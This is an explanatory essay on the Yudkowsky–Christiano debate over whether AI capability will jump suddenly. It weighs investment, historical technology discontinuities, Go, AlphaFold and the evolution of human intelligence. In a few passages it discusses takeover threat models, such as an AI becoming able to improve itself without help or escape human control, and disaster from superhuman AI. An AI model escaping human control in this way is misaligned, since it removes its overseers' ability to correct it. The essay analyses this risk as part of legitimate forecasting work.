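The investor Peter Thiel uses "secrets" to mean truths that people could discover but that few know yet. He thinks innovation has slowed partly because people stopped believing in secrets and so stopped looking for them. Yudkowsky says Christiano's picture requires that no important secrets remain when people build general intelligence. In that picture, he says, everyone who matters already knows which path leads there and how profitable it will be, and has invested accordingly.

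High total spending on AI doesn't guarantee smooth progress. Suppose the world has spent $1 trillion on AI research, but only $20 million of it on the approach that will turn out to matter. If a company then puts $1 billion into that approach, total spending rises by 0.1 per cent, while spending on the approach grows to about fifty times what it was. By Christiano's own reasoning, a group that is large compared with all previous work can make giant improvements. The earlier trillion dollars makes such a jump less likely only if it was spent on that approach or produced tools that also work for it.

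Yudkowsky thinks people routinely miss opportunities of this kind. Otherwise, he says, vaccine factories would have been ready before Covid-19, because somebody would have worked out how much money the factories could make in a pandemic. He also points to the Chinese property company Evergrande, whose troubles he had been reading about for several weeks before related markets fell sharply in September 2021. If traders can react so late in markets that almost anyone can enter, he sees no reason to trust investors in AI to act early enough to make its effects smooth. Christiano replied that the overall market had fallen only a few per cent. That is a fair point about the size of the surprise, but Yudkowsky had meant the larger swings in stocks close to Evergrande.

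Christiano's stronger reply is that a technique that helped with problem-solving in general would probably also help with something people already do with machine learning, and he expects they would then notice and invest in it. He also asked for examples, other than nuclear weapons, of technologies that had the kind of sudden impact Yudkowsky described. Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which Christiano thought needed years of improvement before it was important. The example isn't enough for Yudkowsky's case. Secrets do exist, but one can cause a sudden takeoff only if it stays neglected until somebody has a version powerful enough to be decisive.

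Yudkowsky doesn't claim that this has to happen. He allows that general intelligence might come from further work on technology that has already made people rich. He can even imagine it arriving while many companies are rushing to profit from that technology, though he finds that "a bit less" plausible. He thinks the leader could still be well ahead in that case, as the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC was ahead of rivals who were also spending billions. Yudkowsky objects that Christiano treats crowded, well-informed industries as the normal case, when in his view only certain mature industries are like that.

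### The trend that somebody finds afterwards

Yudkowsky complains that hindsight can make any history look orderly. He imagines that if his own prediction came true and somebody survived, that person would fit a curve to some chart that included the last three years and conclude that nothing had departed from the trend. "Trend lines permit anything," he told Christiano. He doesn't remember AI researchers saying, a year before AlphaGo, that programs were about to beat the best human Go players. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, gave AlphaGo about a 20 per cent chance of beating Lee Sedol in their 2016 match, and Yudkowsky didn't disagree with them at the time.

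Yudkowsky and Christiano then argued over the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose 1988 book *Mind Children* extended a chart of computer power into the future. Moravec expected supercomputers costing $10 million to have enough computing power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and home computers costing $1,000 to catch up with them by 2030. Yudkowsky credits him with getting the chart right but thinks he got everything else wrong, because AI also depended on better algorithms, which Moravec had left out. Christiano thought Moravec had meant the later date, and that a forecast of about 2030 would make him one of the most accurate people of his time. Yudkowsky thought this illustrated his complaint that a later reader can choose whichever date looks better. Christiano did find some support in the book, in a passage where Moravec predicts human equivalence in forty years.

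But the chart of Go programs that Christiano used came from 2014, before AlphaGo existed, so people hadn't invented every trend afterwards. In Shulman and Yudkowsky, Shulman says that the earlier trend, together with DeepMind's large increase in spending, was a big part of why he bet on AlphaGo to beat Lee. So at least one person reasoned this way in advance and won money against the superforecasters' odds.

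Yudkowsky's better example is the speed of computer chips. In 2000, clock speeds had been rising every year and home computers were getting noticeably faster. That trend later stopped, but people could chart another measure of computing power and say that progress had continued. He expects the trends in AI graphs to break in the same way, and expects the graphs to stop tracking practical effects even before that. Shulman accepted that trends fail more often the further they are extended. The relation between compute and error had held while compute grew by a factor of 100 million or more, which made him confident about the next hundredfold increase but not about the next ten-billionfold one.

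None of this favours a sudden takeoff by itself. Christiano asked why a messy, unpredictable world should support Yudkowsky's prediction over any other, and Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky was in one respect more confident than Christiano, because he expected powerful AI soon. If hindsight makes the past look too orderly, everyone should be less sure about the future, and anyone who believes in a threshold still needs separate reasons for it.

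### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the question in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they answer "Probably" to *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* They accept that some measures of progress look smooth. For example, the research group METR has found that the length of task AI systems can complete has grown roughly exponentially for several years. But a quantity can rise smoothly and still have violent results when it passes a certain level, as in a nuclear chain reaction.

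They don't say how far away such a level is. A model three or four times larger might be enough, or AI might need a new design and another decade of research. The missing piece could be long-term memory, the ability to keep learning after training, or several abilities that must all become good enough together. The possibility that a model three or four times larger would be enough looks less alarming given their estimate that models grew about a thousandfold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That is about five successive fourfold increases, and none had an effect close to that of the arrival of human beings. A sixth might, but most such increases evidently don't cross a decisive threshold.

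The supplement also says that the book's main argument doesn't need a fast takeoff. It calls one "decently likely" but predicts disaster either way if AI keeps improving until it surpasses people. It treats the possibility of a threshold mainly as a reason to act early. A review in Lawfare objected that the book's thesis depends on three open questions, including what happens before the first superhuman AI. The objection seems fair, because a long period with strong but manageable systems would at least give people more chances to find and correct mistakes.

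Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of general AI at the Astera Institute, made a more specific case for a sudden takeoff in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). "Foom" is slang for a sudden, runaway rise in ability. Byrnes expects a new kind of AI, far more powerful and needing far less compute, to appear in a world that is unprepared for it. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" is still undiscovered, and offers the human brain as proof that something of the sort can exist. Byrnes also argues that the new AI might have no useful weaker version. Language models became useful early because they imitate what people have written. He thinks that without this help, building an AI that is relevant at all is only slightly easier than building a superintelligent one.

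If he is right, Christiano's point about expensive experiments is much weaker. A commenter on *Foom and doom 1* estimated that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that a training run of about that size now costs roughly $200,000. If a method worked at this scale and improved with size, a large company could then do a run a thousand times bigger for $200 million. But thousands of groups can afford $200,000, so if the method were easy to find, one of them would probably find an early, clumsy version before anyone had perfected it.

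A critic of *Foom and doom 1* replied that a method with a simple core can still take a long time to develop. A thirty-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but researchers took many years to reach them. Developers could also make the new method useful earlier by combining it with imitation or with existing language models. In early 2026 the podcast host Liron Shapira returned to the subject in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, after the coding program Claude Code surprised him by becoming so capable while remaining friendly and willing to accept correction. Byrnes expects the danger to come from a different kind of AI, so better language models don't refute him. But they do give developers of any new method more to build on, and the method would have to perform better before it looked like a leap.

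## Do large, well-funded technologies make fewer jumps?

If Christiano is right, jumps should be rare in the history of technology, and most should be in measures that hardly anyone was paying to improve. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) is the most thorough attempt to count them. It provides good evidence that large jumps are uncommon, but much weaker evidence that investment prevents them.

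### What AI Impacts counted

The researchers looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. For each one, they chose measures with usable records, decided whether past progress looked linear or exponential, and compared every new data point with that trend. They counted how many years the new progress would have taken at the past rate and subtracted the years since the previous data point, so a hundred years' worth of progress in five years counts as a jump of 95 years.

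They called a jump large if it was worth at least a hundred years of progress, and judged it clear if it lay well outside any plausible continuation of the earlier trend. They found 88 jumps of more than ten years in 38 trends. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and clear, and ten events produced those 14.

| Event | Measure | Size in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
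| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
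| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

About a third of the trends had at least one large, clear jump. Because the researchers went looking for jumps, AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies. Katja Grace, one of the study's main authors, still came away thinking that jumps were "more common than I thought previously". She calculated in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) that large, clear jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of the progress in an average trend.

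The size of some jumps depends heavily on the assumed shape of the earlier trend. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which makes it about 400 years early if ships normally grow exponentially. But the growth of the British navy's largest ships had been closer to a hyperbola, and Grace finds that the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early relative to that curve. A forecaster who expects accelerating growth will therefore count fewer jumps in the same history.

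### Features jump more than performance

Jumps were concentrated in what AI Impacts calls product features, qualities such as a ship's size that are useful but aren't the product's main purpose. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six trends came closer to measuring a product's overall performance, such as the cotton a worker could clean in a day. They had two jumps in total, neither large.

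This is what Christiano would expect, since people can often push one feature a long way by sacrificing others. The *Great Eastern* apparently never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years, and nobody built a bigger ship for about four decades. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, fired shells 25 miles into the air, but they carried little explosive and the gun could hit only city-sized targets. Perhaps armies could have built such a gun earlier but saw no point.

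The pattern is weaker evidence about the effect of funding, though. Navies and armies were well funded and still produced jumps in features. A measure of overall performance also combines many features, so it would tend to be smoother than any one of them even in a poorly funded field.

Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

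### Has anyone tested the effect of investment?

A proper test would record how much effort went into each trend and check whether trends that received more effort jumped less. AI Impacts didn't do this, and Grace lists it as an open question. By her dates, seven of the nine events since 1900 that caused a clear jump of any size happened by 1960, although the world has spent far more on research since then. This is only weak evidence that greater investment leads to fewer jumps, because nine events are too few to show a trend and much else changed after 1960.

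A commenter on the 2021 conversations thought that several of the jumps in the study came from sudden increases in investment. If so, a large, steady budget might keep progress smooth, while a rapidly growing one might not. Christiano allows for this by making an exception for sudden increases in spending.

Research on technology costs comes closer to a test. An experience curve relates the cost of a product, *c*, to the total amount ever produced, *q*, through the formula *c* = *A* × *q*^(−*b*). If each doubling of *q* cuts the cost by 20 per cent, and *q* doubles every two years, the cost falls by about 11 per cent a year. Extending that yearly fall would give the same forecast without using production data. In *How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2018) tested the method on 51 products and technologies and found that it worked reasonably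 well, often giving much the same results as assuming a steady exponential fall.

That is good evidence that costs tend to follow trends. But when production grows steadily, nobody can tell from costs alone whether effort or the passage of time is responsible for the trend. The method also depends on records of cost and production, which are scarce for new inventions.

The same approach could test Christiano's claim directly. Suppose the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random error with standard deviation *K*. A forecaster who estimates the fixed amount from *m* years of data and looks *t* years ahead will make errors with a standard deviation of *K*√(*t* + *t*²/*m*). With ten years of data and a five-year forecast, a *K* of 0.10 gives a typical error of about 30 per cent, and a *K* of 0.03 gives about 9 per cent. Christiano's theory implies that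 *K* falls as investment rises. Lafond and colleagues set out to measure forecast accuracy, not to test this prediction. The evidence so far supports the claim that jumps are rare in measures close to what people pay for, but it doesn't show whether investment is the reason.

### The first aeroplane and the Atlantic

Yudkowsky thinks the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 shows how abruptly a technology can start to work. He says the brothers had built earlier machines, but not "prototypes that flew but 80% slower". Yet the first flight was hardly a jump on measures that people already used. Cotra had granted that it was a jump in height flown, but balloons had reached 4,000 metres by 1784. The aeroplane's top speed was about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have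 been about six years ahead of the ships. It was a jump mainly on measures that began with it, such as the distance flown by a powered heavier-than-air machine, and AI Impacts excludes such cases.

The jump in travel came sixteen years later. Aeroplanes had been getting faster all that time, but their speed didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly some 1,600 miles without stopping. John Alcock and Arthur Brown did this in 1919 in a modified bomber, averaging about four times the speed of the fastest liner. They carried no paying passengers, and airlines took decades more to replace the ships.

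Intercontinental missiles crossed a similar threshold. A missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross an ocean it must already be travelling at thousands of miles an hour when it starts coasting. The first one to do this was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. Grace points out that anyone comparing the trends in rocket and aircraft speeds could have predicted this.

Yudkowsky is right that gradual technical progress can have a sudden effect, as these two examples show. Christiano can answer that the gradual progress was visible. But it was a useful warning only because people knew how wide the Atlantic was. Nobody knows how capable an AI has to be before it can improve itself without help or escape human control, so people might not be able to predict when the jump will come, even from a smooth, public trend.

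### The atomic bomb

Christiano told Yudkowsky that he expected AI to be like computers, aeroplanes, solar panels "or basically anything else", while Yudkowsky expected it to be like nuclear weapons. Christiano called the bomb "the outer limit of what looks plausible". Over about a thousand years before the bomb, explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

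However, AI Impacts found no definite improvement in the cost-effectiveness of explosives when nuclear weapons arrived, though it considers the evidence weak. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Christiano thought that a few more years and a few tens of billions more would have brought a significant gain in destruction or deterrence per dollar, but not an absurd one. Yudkowsky replied that one can surely find some graph on which even nuclear weapons look like business as usual.

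Both measures matter. Destruction per dollar shows what a government gave up to get the bomb, but a government facing an enemy who has one cares more about how much a single aircraft can now destroy. Similarly, the first powerful AI could still be dangerous even if it were expensive to run and poor value for money.

The bomb is also hard to fit to any simple rule about investment, because it was both extremely well funded and extremely sudden. Grace suggests several features that may explain the jump. The bomb drew on a newly discovered source of energy, so centuries of work on chemical explosives hadn't used up any of the gains available from nuclear fission. A chain reaction also needs a critical mass of material. And scientists seem not to have realised that a bomb was possible until it was already worth attempting on an enormous scale. But the project sharply increased spending on explosives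 research, so Christiano's exception for sudden spending covers it.

### Go: sixteen years of progress in five

In the 2021 conversations, Christiano measured the jump in Go in two ways. The first was in stones, the handicap given to a weaker player. Programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980, and by 2012 the best played like strong amateurs. By DeepMind's figures, its first AlphaGo was four or five stones better about four years later, and faster hardware explained one of those stones. That put the first AlphaGo close to the trend. DeepMind then added about eight more stones, which left its final system seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. Christiano attributed about three of these to computing power and estimated a lead of perhaps six years.

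He then repeated the calculation in Elo points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent against them. The final system was 3,200 points above the 2012 program, which equals sixteen years of progress at the usual 200 points a year. Five years had passed, so the system was eleven years ahead of the trend.

Christiano attributed at least two of the eleven years to the extra hardware the system used while playing. He also thought its rating was too high, because games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate rating differences at the top of the scale. These corrections reduced the lead to between seven and nine years. In a later note he raised his best guess to ten, and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

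Yudkowsky distrusted stones as a measure, especially at first. He worried that someone had converted Elo into stones after the fact because it made the history look orderly, and he asked what the chess graph would look like in pawn handicaps. Going from a strong amateur to a top professional in four years seemed to him "a HELL of a leap". He also suspected that the 2012 program had earned its amateur rank under unusually favourable conditions. Christiano explained that he used "stone" only to mean a fixed number of Elo points, and Yudkowsky accepted this.

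His doubts about Elo far above human level are harder to answer, and Christiano shared them. Taken literally, a gap of 3,200 points means the weaker program would win about one game in a hundred million. Nobody can check that by playing, so the 3,200 has to be calculated by adding up many smaller gaps, along with any bias in them.

The eleven years were also spread over several versions of the program. If Christiano's count in stones is roughly right, the first AlphaGo was barely ahead of the trend, and most of the lead appeared over the next two years. That looks more like progress speeding up sharply after DeepMind arrived than like a single jump. The difference affects how much warning a similar episode in AI would give.

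Chess is a useful check on Christiano's explanation that Go had been neglected, because programmers had put far more work into chess. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018, as his theory predicts, but two board games are only weak evidence for it. AI Impacts also found no such jump for AlexNet, but it had only two years of earlier contest results to estimate a trend from.

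### AlphaFold

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. It is a harder case for Christiano than Go, because a community of scientists was already competing on a shared test. Yudkowsky says its accuracy shocked them, even after the first AlphaFold had surprised them. Unlike its predecessor, AlphaFold 2 was accurate enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape.

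Christiano accepted that this was a data point against his view, and thought it was probably an even bigger improvement than the transformer. But he didn't think it was much evidence, because he didn't know how many people had worked on the competing programs. He predicted that DeepMind's team would turn out to be large compared with the other entrants. Yudkowsky guessed that the team had about twenty deep-learning researchers and that earlier efforts had one to three, so they nearly agreed on the numbers.

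They disagreed about what the earlier teams lacked. Yudkowsky wouldn't have been surprised if DeepMind had used a thousand times as much computing power as they had, but he doubted that a small earlier team with the same amount as DeepMind could have come near its result, because he thought they wouldn't have come up with its approach. Christiano asked about using a public copy of the program as a test, and Yudkowsky objected that repeating something is enormously easier than doing it first.

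If Christiano guessed right about the teams, AlphaFold resembles Go because in both cases a big laboratory entered a field of small groups. His theory can then still hold, but only if "neglected" can describe a scientific problem that many experts cared about. A commenter added that forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, hadn't been very surprised by a breakthrough in the field. People can evidently expect an advance without knowing which idea will produce it.

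Christiano expected surprises like this to fade as each area grew. Yudkowsky thought many problems remained that nobody had seriously attacked with machine learning, and he expected more such surprises for as long as that was true.

### Are bridges a fair comparison?

AI Impacts uses the history of technology as a starting point for thinking about AI. It hasn't seen a convincing argument that a large jump is more likely near human-level AI than in technology generally, though it considers the question open. It reached this view when it had verified only about five jumps, and it called the general rate "extremely low", which looks too strong in light of the finished study.

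Rob Bensinger saw no reason why bridges should bear on whether an undiscovered algorithm exists. He thought thousands of smooth trends in other technologies should barely affect anyone's opinion, compared with how much humans changed the world or what an AI system can already do. Yudkowsky agreed, and compared relying on those trends to asking, near the dawn of humanity, how surprising it would be for a species to leave the atmosphere, given how high earlier species had flown.

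Cotra answered that nobody was using bridges to predict how much AI will eventually matter. She thinks the record shows how often a single idea brings an enormous improvement. Shulman added to his argument about the law of large numbers by saying that, over decades, AI had passed human ability in many areas, wherever people kept working on them. He took this as direct evidence of smoother progress than the rise of modern humans.

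These answers show that the record is relevant, but not how much weight it deserves. By Grace's count, an average trend has about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large, clear jump in any year, or about 1 per cent in a decade. If somebody then finds evidence that is twenty times as probable if a jump is coming than if one is not, the ten-year chance rises to about 17 per cent. A specific argument can therefore overcome a low starting probability, but only if it is strong.

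The base rate of big jumps is uncertain. One reader of the conversations went through 50 technologies, not chosen for their jumps, and judged that 12 (24 per cent) had made a big jump. Rohin Shah argued that the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5 per cent, because people had worked on AI for sixty years and might already have found the easiest gains. A jump near human level is also a more specific prediction than a jump at some point in the technology's history.

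Bensinger had said that people should predict the nuclear bomb's power by doing the physics and ignoring the history of steam engines and telescopes. Shah agreed that there may have been good reasons to expect a jump before anyone tested a bomb, because it relied on entirely new physics, but his main point was that he saw nothing comparable in AI. Yudkowsky's candidate for something comparable is general intelligence. Nobody can yet calculate its effects as physicists could calculate the energy in uranium, so he and Bensinger rely heavily on the one existing example, the human species.

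## What the evolution of human intelligence shows

Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived only a few million years ago. They still have nearly all their biology in common, but only humans have reached the Moon. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the "brain tech" but less than 10 per cent of the effect on the world. Natural selection can't have spread very many new versions of genes in so short a time. He argues that a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like brain must therefore be enough to produce many new abilities at once. Christiano has called this the best argument for a fast takeoff, though he still thinks it is weak.

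### What natural selection favoured

Christiano answers in "Takeoff speeds" that natural selection wasn't favouring the abilities that later made humans so powerful. A chimpanzee gains almost nothing from being slightly better at science or at building on other animals' discoveries, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could go unused for millions of years. Passing on knowledge also helps the whole group but does little for the individual who passes it on, and selection acts mainly on individuals. Once selection began to favour these abilities, they could improve very quickly.

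AI developers, by contrast, choose designs for their usefulness from the start, so Christiano expects the first general systems to come early and be weak. An AI at the chimpanzee's stage would be far more useful than a chimpanzee, because its developers would have directed its limited intelligence towards work that people want done.

Yudkowsky agrees that progress should look somewhat different when people are aiming for generality. But he says the human case still shows that somewhere in the space of possible designs, "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side". He thinks of this as a core of general reasoning, which engineers might find before weaker methods have had time to change the economy. He also complains that Christiano finds reasons to set the human case aside and then returns to assuming smooth progress, without working out what relation between effort and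 ability would have produced humans.

These two claims are compatible. Human evolution shows that a design close to a chimpanzee's can be much more capable, but it doesn't show whether a gradual route to that ability exists, because natural selection wasn't selecting for one. Saying more would require knowing what changed in the brain.

### Bigger brains or better algorithms?

A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Christiano guessed that the difference between the species was mainly brain size, or the number of neurons, perhaps especially in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer (Christiano and colleagues). Yudkowsky found this so odd that he refused to believe Christiano thought it until Christiano told him so. Yudkowsky thinks better "algorithms", meaning the way neurons are arranged and learn, mattered more.

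Yudkowsky asked why elephants aren't as intelligent as people if brain size is enough. Their brains are three to four times as heavy as ours, and running extra connections between neurons would add little to the energy they already use. Christiano replied that elephants need big brains mostly to operate big bodies, and he thought their brains had relatively few connections.

Cell counts support him on where the neurons are. In *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014), Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues reported 257 billion neurons in the brain of one adult male African elephant, three times the human average. But 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human's but held only 5.6 billion neurons, against about 16 billion in humans. Human cortical counts vary a lot. *The uniqueness of the human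 brain*, a 2024 review, lists three studies with averages from 10 to 21 billion, but even the lowest individual count, 7.2 billion, is above the elephant's.

One reason elephants never evolved more cortical neurons may be that their neurons take up so much room. At its present density, an elephant's cortex would have to weigh over 8 kilograms, nearly twice as much as the elephant's whole brain, to hold as many neurons as a human's. Primates pack neurons far more tightly. In Shulman and Yudkowsky, Shulman cites earlier work by Suzana Herculano-Houzel in which brain mass grows with the number of neurons, *n*, as *n*^1.6 in rodents but only *n*^1.1 in primates. Ten times as many neurons would make a rodent's brain about 40 times heavier and a primate's only about 13 times heavier. Shulman regards the tighter packing as an improvement in hardware, and birds have a similar advantage.

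Shulman also suggested that intelligence is worth perhaps four to ten times less to an animal without hands. But an elephant weighs about forty times as much as a person, so if energy use grows as the three-quarter power of weight, it uses about sixteen times as much energy. On those figures, extra brain would still be more worthwhile for the elephant because it would take a much smaller share of the animal's energy, unless its large neurons need correspondingly more energy to run. Shulman had worried about the same problem and admitted that his explanations weren't fully satisfying.

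Yudkowsky thought large dinosaurs made the problem even clearer, since they could have supported bigger brains long before humans existed. He had no calculation to back this up, and the numbers needed for one can't be obtained from fossils. In 2023 Herculano-Houzel proposed that *Tyrannosaurus rex* resembled monkeys and apes in important mental abilities, partly because she estimated that it had a great many neurons. Caspar, Gutiérrez‐Ibáñez and colleagues reject the comparison in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025). They and the critics they are answering agree that such estimates for dinosaurs are too unreliable to show how intelligent the animals were.

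Christiano found birds and primates more informative. Brain growth appears to have accelerated in both lines, and chimpanzees are already exceptionally intelligent. He inferred that whatever made larger brains worthwhile happened long before humans split from chimpanzees. He thought elephants might well have become much smarter too, given tens of millions more years, and that primates got there first. Yudkowsky answered that accelerating growth in the smarter animals is what one would expect if intelligence depended on algorithms.

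Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky had argued for an improvement in algorithms somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but not for a major one after the split from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky replied that his model didn't require that in the same way. His firmest claim was that early humans' ancestors already had algorithms that benefited more from size, and he thought the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees should have had about 95 per cent of the improvements. He still expected, less firmly, that brain circuits changed in many further ways while human brains were growing.

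This clarification makes the human precedent much weaker support for a sudden takeoff. An early innovation followed by a long period of growth is close to what Christiano expects from AI. He would also accept a few late innovations, each comparable to the step from an older kind of language network to the transformer, provided there had been about ten like them earlier. When Yudkowsky suggested 27 late innovations and 243 earlier ones, Christiano at first accepted that too, then said that 27 steps of that size weren't plausible. By then Yudkowsky was no longer sure what they disagreed about.

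Yudkowsky had hoped that genetic evidence might help, if researchers could date mutations that changed the brain in ways other than its size. Geneticists have since found human mutations that affect brain size and others that affect different features of the brain. Among living species, only humans have working copies of the NOTCH2NL genes, which keep the cells that produce cortical neurons multiplying for longer. Another duplicated gene in humans, SRGAP2C, gives neurons more connections and makes those connections mature more slowly. These discoveries make it unlikely that size alone explains human intelligence, but they don't show how much each change contributed.

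### A chimpanzee on the human scale

Christiano also tried to estimate the effect of brain size from differences among people. People with larger brains tend to score somewhat higher on cognitive tests, and Shulman puts the correlation at 0.3 to 0.4. Christiano extended this relation to a chimpanzee-sized brain and got a score about four standard deviations below the human average, or an IQ of about 40. He thought that was roughly comparable to a chimpanzee, after allowing for modest human adaptations to culture.

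He didn't show his working, but you get a similar figure if you assume that the standard deviation of human brain size is about 10 per cent. On a logarithmic scale, a brain one-third the usual size is then about 11 standard deviations below average, and multiplying by a correlation of 0.35 gives just under four. On an ordinary scale, it is fewer than seven standard deviations below average, which gives about 2.3. Shulman also cites a genetic correlation of 0.24, which would give 2.6 even on the logarithmic scale.

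So the estimate depends heavily on a choice that the human data can hardly test, because almost nobody has a brain anywhere near that small. Yudkowsky also objected that many people with an IQ of 40 have damaged brains, not scaled-down ones, and he didn't think human achievements were "just scaled-up chimpstuff". Christiano's calculation makes it plausible that brain size plays a large role, but it is too sensitive to its assumptions to show that size explains most of the gap.

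### Culture

Like a chimpanzee, a person who grew up alone couldn't build a spaceship. Much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees may come from culture, which lets each generation start with what earlier ones learned. If so, a modest improvement in copying, teaching or language could have had enormous effects without a comparable improvement in individual reasoning.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020) uses culture to test Christiano's explanation. If other animals lack cultural skills only because evolution hasn't selected for those skills, a short period of such selection should make these animals much better at accumulating knowledge. Ngo thought it about as likely as not that simple changes could do this. He gave a 45 per cent chance that other species lack advanced culture mainly because selection hasn't directly favoured it, a 40 per cent chance that culture is of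 little use until other abilities are nearly human, and a 15 per cent chance that the skills are too complex for these animals to acquire.

Evolution could plausibly have neglected language because it needs both a speaker and a listener, and a speaker may lie or get nothing in return. But animals have evolved other kinds of altruism despite such problems, often by helping relatives first. Ngo finds it odd that culture never took hold in the same way if a little of it would have helped chimpanzees even more.

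Yudkowsky's view fares better if culture needs other abilities first. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*. The expected number of attempts up to and including the first failure is 1/(1 − *p*), which is 10 at 90 per cent accuracy, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent. Ngo cites research by Lewis and Laland in which culture rapidly becomes more useful as copying becomes more accurate. A small gain in memory or attention could then make culture suddenly worthwhile. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* replied that catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house, so the number of skills a species can pass on may grow gradually. Ngo agreed that his argument wasn't conclusive, but he thought accurate copying mattered more when skills build on one another.

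Ngo also thinks AI researchers will probably miss some simple improvements, as natural selection did. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969, much of the field dismissed neural networks for years. Developers choose how a network learns but don't design its inner workings, so they may not know which ability to encourage next. Ngo gave only a 30 per cent chance that people would continually pursue every simple change that could make AI much more powerful.

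Rohin Shah thought this missed Christiano's point, and compared evolution to a physics student who later needs abstract algebra and learns it quickly. The student improves suddenly because he wasn't studying algebra before, so we can infer little from the jump about how he would have progressed if he had been studying it all along. Shah would expect steady progress even from developers as unintelligent as natural selection, as long as they kept choosing the most useful systems.

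To separate the two explanations, Ngo imagined breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected their progress to be much steadier than human history was, while Ngo leaned slightly the other way. Shah's argument is good when each improvement is useful by itself, but weaker for an ability that is of little use until several others are in place, because developers who select for usefulness have no reason to choose it earlier. Writing the post moved Ngo only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

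Quintin Pope argues in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* that the human leap happened for reasons specific to evolution. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but developers can copy a trained model exactly, and language models start by learning from an enormous record of human culture. AI is therefore unlikely to cross the same threshold in copying that early humans may have crossed. It could still cross a threshold when it becomes able to add to that record without human help.

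### How much one case can tell us

Even the rise of humans may not have been a jump. Christiano says that brains were growing unusually fast millions of years ago and that culture was accelerating by tens of thousands of years ago, so the final burst followed a visible trend. Yudkowsky doubts that Christiano could have predicted it at the time. He says an observer twenty thousand years ago might still have found hand axes unimpressive compared with a wasp's sting.

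If brain size explains most of the difference, larger AI models should become more capable in a fairly predictable way, but not necessarily slowly. Training a model three times as large on three times as much data takes about nine times the compute. If training compute rose fourfold each year, developers could achieve that increase in about nineteen months. If the decisive change was instead a late improvement in algorithms, a new AI design could raise capability much more suddenly. Yudkowsky thought that if language models stopped improving with size and needed a new design to get much further, this would favour the view that humans differ in kind from their common ancestor with chimpanzees.

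The human case is also a poor guide to how easy such a design is to find, because anyone who asks the question belongs to a species that evolved high intelligence, however unlikely that was. Birds and primates evolved larger brains separately, which is better evidence that some of the earlier steps are not extremely rare. It doesn't show the same for the later steps, since neither chimpanzees nor crows have built a civilisation.

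Christiano argues that the more plausible his explanation is, the less the human leap should change anyone's mind. Suppose that, before looking at human history, someone thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that natural selection neglected useful intelligence in the way he describes. If such neglect would reliably produce a leap, then the leap is at most 3.3 times as probable on Yudkowsky's view as on Christiano's. A person who started with 20 per cent confidence in Yudkowsky's view should end with no more than about 45 per cent. If Christiano's explanation had only a 5 per cent chance, the same person could reach 83 per cent. Yudkowsky replies that theories made to explain away awkward evidence often deserve a low starting probability. Much of the disagreement about this precedent therefore depends on how plausible Christiano's account of natural selection would have seemed before looking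 at human history.

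## Do AI's efficiency gains come from many small ideas or a few large ones?

Researchers can train an AI model with and without a new method and measure how much compute the method saves, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution with one improvement left out. In September 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to predict how much compute future methods would save. This was the most direct test of their disagreement that they found.

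### The factor-of-four test

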